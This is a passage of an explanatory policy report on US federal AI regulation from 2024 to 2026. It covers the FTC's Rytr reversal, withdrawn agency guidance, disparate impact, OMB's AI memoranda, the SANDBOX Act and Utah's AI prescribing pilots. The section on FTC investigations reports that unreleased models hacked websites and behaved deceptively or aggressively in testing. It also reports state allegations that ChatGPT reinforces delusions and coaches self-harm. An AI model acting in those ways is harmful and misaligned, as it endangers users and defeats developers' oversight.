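In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson had argued that the case against Rytr would equally condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or typewriters. But Rytr's tool, unlike those products, could invent a customer's experience. Consumer Reports (2024), a product-testing organisation that supported the settlement, offered a closer comparison in Qchex, a company the FTC successfully sued for letting customers create cheques on any bank account number without reasonable safeguards against fraud. Consumer Reports argued that companies must take cost-effective precautions against foreseeable misuse, especially if a product's design makes misuse likely, but it did not think they should be liable for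 every fraud a customer commits.

The 2025 decision is right that the complaint had a gap, because the FTC did not allege that subscribers had published false reviews. Proof that they had would have made the case much stronger. The decision is less convincing on what Rytr had reason to know. Ferguson and Meador mentioned users who generated "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews but not the one who generated 83,000, which is hard to explain innocently. The FTC could also have narrowed the ban, for instance by allowing the feature if users supplied the facts and Rytr limited the number of reviews they could generate.

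AI policy mattered less to the decision than the FTC's announcement suggests. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that the settlement unduly burdened innovation because Rytr had broken no law, an argument that would not help a company that had. They promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive people or that lie about what their AI can do. Reed Smith notes that the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about fake reviews on the same day. The commission was still enforcing the law against fake reviews, but it no longer held Rytr, a toolmaker, responsible for them.

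### Dropped proposals and deleted advice

In July 2023, the SEC proposed conflict-of-interest rules for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, including AI. It wanted to stop firms from using the technology to steer investors towards choices that benefit the firm at the investor's expense, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). For example, a firm might use AI to find which trading-app notifications make a customer trade more often, because more trading earns the firm money even though it tends to lose the customer money.

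The SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. No firm's duties changed, because the rules had never taken effect. According to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*, most observers had already doubted that the new commission would adopt them. A future commission that wants such rules must issue a new proposal and take public comments again. Brokers must still act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend an investment, and advisers still owe their clients a duty of loyalty. The broker's duty may not cover an app that encourages trading without recommending anything in particular, a gap the SEC had hoped to close.

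The EEOC published advice in 2022 on how hiring software can disadvantage disabled applicants, and in 2023 on how employers can check such software for racial and other disparities. It warned employers that they could be liable even if another company designed the software. It removed both documents from its website in late January 2025, days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew guidance on many subjects, including an October 2024 document about companies that sell employers reports or algorithmic scores about workers. The bureau had explained that the Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply to these products. If it does, an employer needs the worker's permission to obtain a report, and the worker can dispute errors in it. The withdrawal did not change these rights, because they come from the Act, but workers and employers may be less aware of them.

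Withdrawing guidance removes a barrier only if the guidance went beyond what the law requires. If it accurately explained the law, employers still have the same duties and a greater need for legal advice. In September 2025, after both agencies had withdrawn their guidance, OSTP recommended guidance as a way to clarify unclear law.

### Disparate impact

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. Congress added disparate impact to Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination, in 1991. The theory has also gained recognition in housing and credit law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

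Suppose an employer uses AI to choose which of 1,000 applicants to interview, and the software has no information about race.

| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Black | 400 | 72 | 18% |

The ratio of the two rates is 18% ÷ 30% = 0.6. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The employer would have had to interview 96 Black applicants, 24 more than it did, to reach 0.8. A gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 50,000 times if the software were equally likely to select people from either group.

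The employer can still defend the software by showing that its criteria are related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective method that produces a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For instance, the software might favour people who live near the office. If dropping that criterion would raise the selection rate for Black applicants to 27% and produce equally good hires, an employer that insisted on keeping it would probably lose.

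These applicants would generally have no case under the intent standard that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed to OSTP. But a model can learn such a pattern from past data without its developer or the employer noticing.

On 23 April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), all agencies must give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability, and officials must review pending cases and past judgments that rely on it. The attorney general must also repeal or amend regulations that provide for it under Title VI, the statute against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that agencies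 are to drop cases and also ask courts to lift orders the agencies have already won.

Trump argues that this liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race. That can happen, since a cautious employer may drop a useful test to avoid a lawsuit, and proving that a test predicts performance costs money. But the law already limits such balancing. An employer with that proof can lawfully keep the test despite a disparity, and Title VII has prohibited adjusting test scores by race since 1991.

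The EEOC closed its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions of its Title VI regulations without first taking public comment. The repeal went further than declining to enforce the provisions, because a later administration would need a new rule to restore them.

### The FTC's investigations of AI companies

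The FTC also opened investigations during this period. In September 2025, three months before it released Rytr from its settlement, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of AI companions on children and teenagers. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of an offence.

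The FTC began a broader investigation in the summer of 2026, after several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official described the investigation on 30 September as an industry-wide probe into the dangers that AI may pose to consumers.

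On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as first reported by Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

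The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and a dangerous incident in testing is not by itself a consumer protection violation. If no consumer was hurt, an unfairness claim would face the objection Ferguson and Meador raised in Rytr's case. A deception claim may be easier to bring, because the FTC could check whether a company advertised its safeguards as effective while its own records showed otherwise. That may be why the agency asked for both marketing materials and incident reports.

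Anthropic had also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demands for testimony appear to confirm that warning. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI received a similar subpoena and people at other AI companies received demands to testify. But a political motive is harder to rule out than it once was, because Ferguson co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force and the president has been able to fire FTC commissioners at will since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

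### What happens when federal agencies do not act

The view that existing law is sufficient for AI depends on that law being enforced, and federal agencies have fewer resources to enforce it than they did. For fiscal year 2026, the FTC requested $383.6 million, down from a budget of $425.7 million the year before, and about 1,100 staff to cover consumer protection and competition across the economy. In July 2025, Congress cut the maximum that the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The bureau's leaders had tried that April to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but court orders delayed the dismissals.

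The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can seek fines if the company breaks a specific rule, such as the one on fake reviews, or an earlier FTC order. Setting aside Rytr's settlement therefore also removed the threat of fines if the company offered the service again.

Whether the people harmed can sue for themselves depends on the statute.

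| Federal law | Main federal enforcers | Can the person harmed sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | No, though many state consumer laws allow similar suits |
| Title VII (employment) | EEOC and Justice Department | Yes, including for disparate impact, after filing a complaint with the EEOC |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB, FTC, banking regulators and Justice Department | Yes, but it is disputed whether the Act covers disparate impact |
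| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | Funding agencies and Justice Department | Only for intentional discrimination |

Federal inaction therefore matters most under Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. If a federally funded hospital uses triage software that makes more mistakes with Black patients, and nobody intended this, those patients depend on the government to bring a Title VI case.

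Job applicants are in a stronger position. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of hiring software, after more than 100 employers using its software rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. But most applicants never learn that software rejected them or how it treated other applicants. A federal agency can demand that information before it sues, while a private plaintiff generally has to file a plausible claim first.

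State attorneys general can investigate too. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations after alleging, among other things, that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. On the day the FTC issued its subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under general consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches users to harm themselves or others. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for young users and will keep improving them.

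Such suits can succeed, but slowly. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023 over harm to young users of its social networks. The Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger safety measures for children. Those measures bind only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI responded to the states suing it with a similar call for policies that apply to the whole AI industry.

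## What has changed for the government's own use of AI?

Federal agencies use AI as well as regulate it, and their own procedures can slow adoption, much as regulations can slow it at a company. An official must grant a security approval, called an *authorisation to operate*, before an agency runs a program on its systems. Contracting officers must negotiate purchasing terms. Some agencies' guidance keeps staff from using AI on work computers, which was the only example of a direct hindrance given by the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In April 2025 Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", according to the White House (2025).

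OMB can change many of these procedures by memorandum, without public comment, because they concern only the government's own conduct. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler 2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures that agencies can follow. OMB can also replace them quickly. In January 2025, Trump gave it 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on federal AI, and OMB took 70.

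### The 2024 and 2025 memoranda compared

On 28 March 2024, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first of Biden's memoranda, known as M-24-10. It already directed agencies to remove "unnecessary and unhelpful barriers" to AI, and it required minimum safeguards for two kinds of sensitive use. AI was *rights-impacting* if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services, such as whether to grant a benefit. It was *safety-impacting* if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable assets.

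On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo merged M-24-10's two categories into one, *high-impact* AI.

| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Testing and impact assessment before use, with independent review | Required | Required |
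| Monitoring, training of operators, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Measure differences in performance between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Document effects on civil rights and plans to reduce harm; monitor for violations of the law |
| Notice | Tell people when the use of AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No such duty |
| Choosing a human instead | Offer the choice where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
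| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Exempting a use on OMB's list of sensitive purposes | Chief AI officer only, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Pilot programmes | No general exemption in real-world conditions | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
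| Waiving a safeguard | Chief AI officer only | Chief AI officer only |
| Inventory of AI uses | Annual | Annual |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much of the earlier policy remains, and the table largely supports that reading. For example, agencies must still stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the requirements.

The main cuts affect what people can find out and choose. A veteran whose claim an agency rejects can still appeal, but if the letter does not mention that software scored the claim, the veteran has no reason to ask whether the software misread the medical record. The change on discrimination could also let errors go unnoticed. In the hospital triage example, an agency following M-24-10 would have had to measure the AI system's error rate in each group. Under M-25-21, it might check only the overall rate and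 miss differences between groups.

A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB used the same words for this test in both memoranda, though *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the new test as more permissive. OMB instead loosened the pilot exemption, for which it set no maximum size or length, and the rules on who may decide that a listed use is not high-impact.

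In hiring, for example, OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). In practice, there is little difference between supporting an evaluation and being a principal basis for the decision. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected 480 people, even though a person makes the final choice.

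### Purchasing

On the same day, OMB replaced its Biden-era purchasing memorandum, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), with M-25-22. Both memoranda aim to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier, and both exclude common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

Buying AI remains complicated under OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). An agency must assemble a team of specialists, judge whether the likely uses are high-impact, and test products as far as practicable. Its contracts must cover privacy, continued testing and the cost of switching suppliers, and must bar the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. OMB also told agencies to buy American-made AI as far as the law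 allows, which narrows their choice.

The security approval also remains, and later in 2025 the Chamber of Commerce complained about how long suppliers wait for it. OMB told agencies to update their approval processes where necessary, but it had asked for much the same in 2024.

In footnotes to both April memoranda, OMB referred agencies to M-21-06, its 2020 guidance on regulating private-sector AI. OMB evidently still considered that guidance current, but it did not mention the regulatory plans that most agencies never published.

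### "Unbiased" language models

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB carried it out on 11 December with M-26-04, which covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the order's two principles:

- *Truth-seeking.* A model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
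- *Ideological neutrality.* Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must write these principles into every new contract for a language model. They must also ask the supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, such as a model card, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the supplier's bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, or any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

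M-26-04 creates a barrier because it raises the cost of selling AI to the government. The title of the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* also describes it as an imposition. The paperwork should cost large developers little, since they typically write most of it anyway, and OMB advised agencies not to demand secrets such as a model's weights. Resellers may struggle more because they depend on the developer for information.

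Uncertainty could be a bigger burden on suppliers than paperwork, because OMB set no threshold for neutrality. A model might state a well-supported scientific finding that some officials consider partisan. The supplier could defend the answer as truth-seeking, but would not know in advance whether the agency would agree.

Hickok (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the memorandum lets suppliers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. M-26-04 may therefore burden suppliers without giving agencies much reliable evidence of bias.

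OMB's guidance on model cards is also in tension with federal health policy. Eleven days after OMB told agencies to ask for model cards or similar summaries, the health department proposed to stop requiring model cards in certified health records, so hospitals might lose information that federal buyers would be entitled to.

A standard contract clause could reduce the cost of negotiating such terms agency by agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued an AI clause around the end of September 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters on the clause were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

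### Are agencies using more AI?

Agencies report far more uses of AI than they did in 2023, but much of the growth came before the April 2025 memoranda. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282.

OMB counted 3,611 uses of AI across 56 federal agencies in 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is 105% more than the article's 2024 figure of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the growth at 69%. The difference seems to come from the 2024 figure, because PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 for that year, and 3,611 is about 69% more than that.

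Brookings also reports that the 2025 total was five times that of 2023, which implies that reported uses roughly tripled in 2024 (5 ÷ 1.69 ≈ 3) before growing by 69% in 2025. They therefore grew faster in the year OMB introduced the stricter safeguards than in the year it relaxed them. It is hard to credit the 2025 memoranda with a trend that was already so strong. The faster growth in 2024 does not show that safeguards encourage adoption, since generative AI was spreading everywhere and agencies were improving their reporting.

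NASA's count also distorts the total. The agency reported 425 uses, up about 2,260% according to FedScoop, which implies it had listed about 18 before. By the Brookings baseline, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the growth in the government's reported uses in 2025.

The inventories are a better guide to the number of AI projects than to how much AI is used. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 entries had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). A single chatbot may serve a whole department, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some widely used commercial tools in consolidated form. Evidence of benefits is scarcer. Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average,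 but he helps run the department's AI programme.

### Are agencies applying the safeguards?

Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with M-25-21, and Langevin reports that most of the plans appeared in September or October. This record is clearly better than that for the regulatory plans due in 2021, most of which the Stanford researchers could not find in late 2022.

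The plans give less detail about how agencies use their discretion. Of the four that Langevin examined, the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. expected to grant no waivers, though the small agency was still writing its waiver procedure. The Department of Homeland Security and GSA did not disclose whether they had any. OMB requires every agency to publish a summary of its waivers or state that it has none, but there seems to be no public government-wide count.

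A total for high-impact uses would not mean much either, because FedScoop found that agencies vary widely in how they disclose them. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have found similar problems:

- The Small Business Administration needed an AI governance board and a better way of classifying high-impact uses, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. OMB's deadline for such boards had passed in July 2025, more than a year earlier.
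- The Internal Revenue Service tracked its checks on the data behind high-impact models inconsistently, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

Some agencies have loosened their internal rules further. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that recordkeeping rules need not apply to AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). This spares employees from archiving trivial requests. But if someone used a chatbot to help draft the reasons for a decision, a missing record could make that decision harder to appeal.

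*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's October 2026 policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, even for prohibited uses. OMB's narrower test should still govern waivers of OMB's own safeguards, since a department cannot relax OMB's instructions by itself. But the chief AI officer alone can now waive the department's additional bans.

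### Safeguards that need staff

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had enough staff and contract support. According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rojas wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to do the work and then report back, but only if they had minimal access and the agency monitored its networks continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop because of the threat AI poses to security.

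Rojas was talking about IT systems, not decisions on benefits or loans, and he was not announcing department policy. But the same shortage would weaken most of the safeguards in M-25-21, because agencies need people to review assessments independently, train operators, oversee decisions and hear appeals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system recommends decisions on 2,400 claims a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every claim would take 50 employees working eight hours each. If the agency cuts the team to 30, they can either spend six minutes on each claim or check 60% of the claims properly and leave the rest. The agency could say in either case that humans oversee the system. Rushed reviewers are also more likely to accept whatever the software recommends.

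Under M-25-21, an agency that can no longer provide adequate oversight has two formal options. It can stop using the system, which may be impossible if the employees who used to do the work have left. Alternatively, its chief AI officer can waive the oversight requirement on the ground that finding more reviewers would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency could therefore use staff cuts to justify removing a safeguard that OMB chose to keep.

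## Can temporary waivers do the work of new rules?

An agency can also use a waiver as an experiment. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets a company try a product without complying with a particular rule, under supervision and for a limited time. OMB encouraged such pilots in M-21-06, NHTSA's exemption for Zoox works in a similar way, and European Union law also provides for sandboxes. A typical trial runs like this:

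1. The company describes its product, identifies the rule that stands in its way and explains why it needs relief.
2. The regulator decides whether to waive the rule and sets conditions, such as insurance, a limit on customers or a person who checks the AI system's output.
3. The company offers the product and reports its results and any accidents.
4. The waiver expires, unless the regulator extends it or ends it early.
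5. The regulator or the legislature uses the results to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the rule.

If nobody amends the rule, the company must comply with it again when the waiver ends.

### The SANDBOX Act

On 10 September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to create a sandbox for the whole federal government, run by OSTP. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let anyone subject to federal jurisdiction apply if they had a business in the United States or planned to set one up soon. Applicants would list each rule they wanted waived, describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them.

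OSTP would have 14 days to send the application to every agency responsible for a rule on the list. Each agency would have 90 days to decide on its own rules, and could ask for 30 more. The agency would weigh the benefits, including jobs and the efficiency of the applicant's business, against risks to health and safety, economic damage to consumers, and unfair or deceptive practices. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection and could go ahead. If the agency refused, the applicant could appeal to OSTP's director, who would have 60 days to decide and could approve the waiver over the agency's objection.

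OSTP would then have 45 days to send a successful applicant a written agreement. Without extensions or appeals, the process would take at most 14 + 90 + 45 = 149 days, or about five months, plus the time needed to sign. NHTSA took eleven months to decide on Zoox's application.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was violating its agreement and could not correct the violation.

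Agencies could waive rules and guidance, including rules that a statute required them to write, but not the statute itself. *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists health privacy, export controls and hiring as areas where companies might seek relief. Banks would still have to give reasons for refusing credit, because a statute requires it, but they could get relief in other areas. Lawfare reports that the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, wants generative AI excluded from the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on bank models, which could be waived because it is not a statute.

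### From waiver to repeal

Cruz also included a route to permanent repeal. Each year, soon after 1 May, OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. But the director could add any other rule "for any reason", and would have to explain why Congress should change even rules that agencies had refused to waive.

Congress could act on the list by a joint resolution, which committees could hold up for only 10 legislative days. The House would debate it for two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to take up the resolution, but Cruz's text does not limit debate on the resolution itself, so they might still be able to demand 60 votes at that stage. Unlike the Congressional Review Act, this procedure would cover rules of any age.

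The bill appears to have stalled. In June 2026 the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, listed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction, and there is no sign of a vote since then. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cruz could reintroduce it, but Democrats take over the majority that month, as Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

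Two other proposals came up in 2026. Senator Mike Lee's PIONEER Act, introduced in March, would put OIRA in charge of a sandbox for products of all kinds, according to congress.wiki. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, included "AI Innovation Labs" for financial firms. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 organisations objected that firms could use AI in these labs without supervision or enforcement.

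### Arguments over the bill

Regulators often cannot tell how to rewrite a rule for AI until they have seen AI in use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that if AI produces far more candidate drugs, small changes to FDA's approval process may not be enough, and "try-first" experiments could help the agency redesign it. A waiver is also easier to reverse than a repeal, because the old rule returns automatically when the waiver ends. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told senators that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

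A sandbox could also help small firms that lack the money to wait years for an amendment. Cruz's bill does little to ensure this. OSTP could help applicants with the paperwork, but the largest companies could apply as often as they liked and can more easily pay for the legal and risk analysis.

Lawfare points out that many of Cruz's public arguments, such as competition with China, support deregulating AI in general rather than sandboxes in particular. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the progressive Center for American Progress, goes further and calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

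The text of Cruz's bill supports the charge that it is too broad. A product or production method qualifies if it uses AI "in whole or in part". A meat-packing plant with AI cameras could ask for a waiver of a limit on its line speed, even though the limit has nothing to do with AI. The agency could refuse, but the bill doesn't limit the number of rules per application or customers per trial.

Critics also object to the power the bill would give the White House. Goodwin's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* warns that officials could hand out waivers as political favours. The OSTP director could apply for a waiver and, if the agency refused, overrule it. Any company could then apply to use that waiver by signing its own agreement. This comes close to suspending a rule for a whole industry without public comment, since agencies would have to consult only "the private sector and technical experts". The Foundation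 for American Innovation's argument does not depend on these powers, because it praised sandboxes run by individual regulators such as FDA, which can learn from a trial without OSTP making the final decision.

If an agency does not act on a waiver application within 90 days, the bill says that OSTP "may proceed", but OSTP does not have to, and the agency's head must still sign the agreement. Public Citizen, a consumer group, therefore slightly overstates the bill's effect when it says that waivers would be granted automatically after 90 days. Even so, an agency that had lost staff could lose control of a rule by falling behind on its applications.

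Cruz had already addressed the loss of protection when he introduced the bill, saying that "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass" (White, in *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox*). The bill preserves consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages or a court order, and it would require companies to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. But a lawsuit compensates people only after the harm. Agencies also would not have to weigh discrimination, privacy or pollution, except where these threaten health or count as an unfair practice. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which may not cover an unaffordable loan.

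The length of the waivers is hard to justify if they are meant as experiments. Opponents argue in a letter published by the Writers Guild of America West that ten years is far longer than any pilot needs. After a decade without a rule, a company will have built its business around not complying, so restoring the rule becomes much harder. The title of the National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) suggests that some supporters of sandboxes want changes too.

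### Results from finance

Financial regulators have more experience with sandboxes. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) examines financial technology firms in a British programme. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. This is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies, but it does not show that customers were better off. The British regulator also gave firms individual advice and restricted licences, so waivers may account for only part of the effect.

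In 2017 the CFPB told Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers, that it did not intend to take action against its model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to share data. The bureau published results from Upstart's own comparison in *An Update on Credit Access and the Bureau's First No-Action Letter* (2019). The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. In 2022 the bureau ended the arrangement at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to change its model without waiting for a review. Other AI developers are likely to face the same conflict, because they will want to update their products and a regulator learns most from a product that stays the same.

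### Utah's programme

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax state rules for AI trials. The office has authorised trials by at least seven companies, beginning in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. The terms described in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* are stricter than Cruz's on most points.

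| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The agency, but OSTP can overrule a refusal | The AI office and the head of the regulating agency |
| If the agency does not reply | OSTP may proceed | No waiver |
| Longest possible waiver | 10 years | 3 years |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours in treatment pilots, which return to full physician review |
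| Ending a waiver early | For a breach, after at least 30 days to correct it | At any time, for any reason |
| Lawsuits by people harmed | Consumers keep their existing rights | Patients keep their rights, and companies must insure themselves |

Doctronic, the first company with a prescribing pilot, uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It charges patients $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At first a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good, physicians check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and eventually only a random sample of about 10%.

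On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The response addressed the immediate safety concern but not when the reviews could safely stop.

The office originally let Doctronic seek approval for lighter review after 250 renewals in total, but now requires 250 in each group of medications. The number of cases matters because, if physicians find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as *p*, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, at the usual 95% confidence level.

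| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 10,000 later cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,130 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | About 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | About 60 |

Under the old terms, 250 renewals spread evenly over ten groups would have put only 25 in each. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones and that physicians notice every error, though automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

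### The acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue new prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Physicians review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample.

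The Utah office's account differs somewhat. At first, the office requires two physicians to approve each prescription. The company can move on only if the AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI misses none of the warning signs that should make it stop. In the long run, the office requires only monthly samples of at least 10% of prescriptions and a review of every reported injury.

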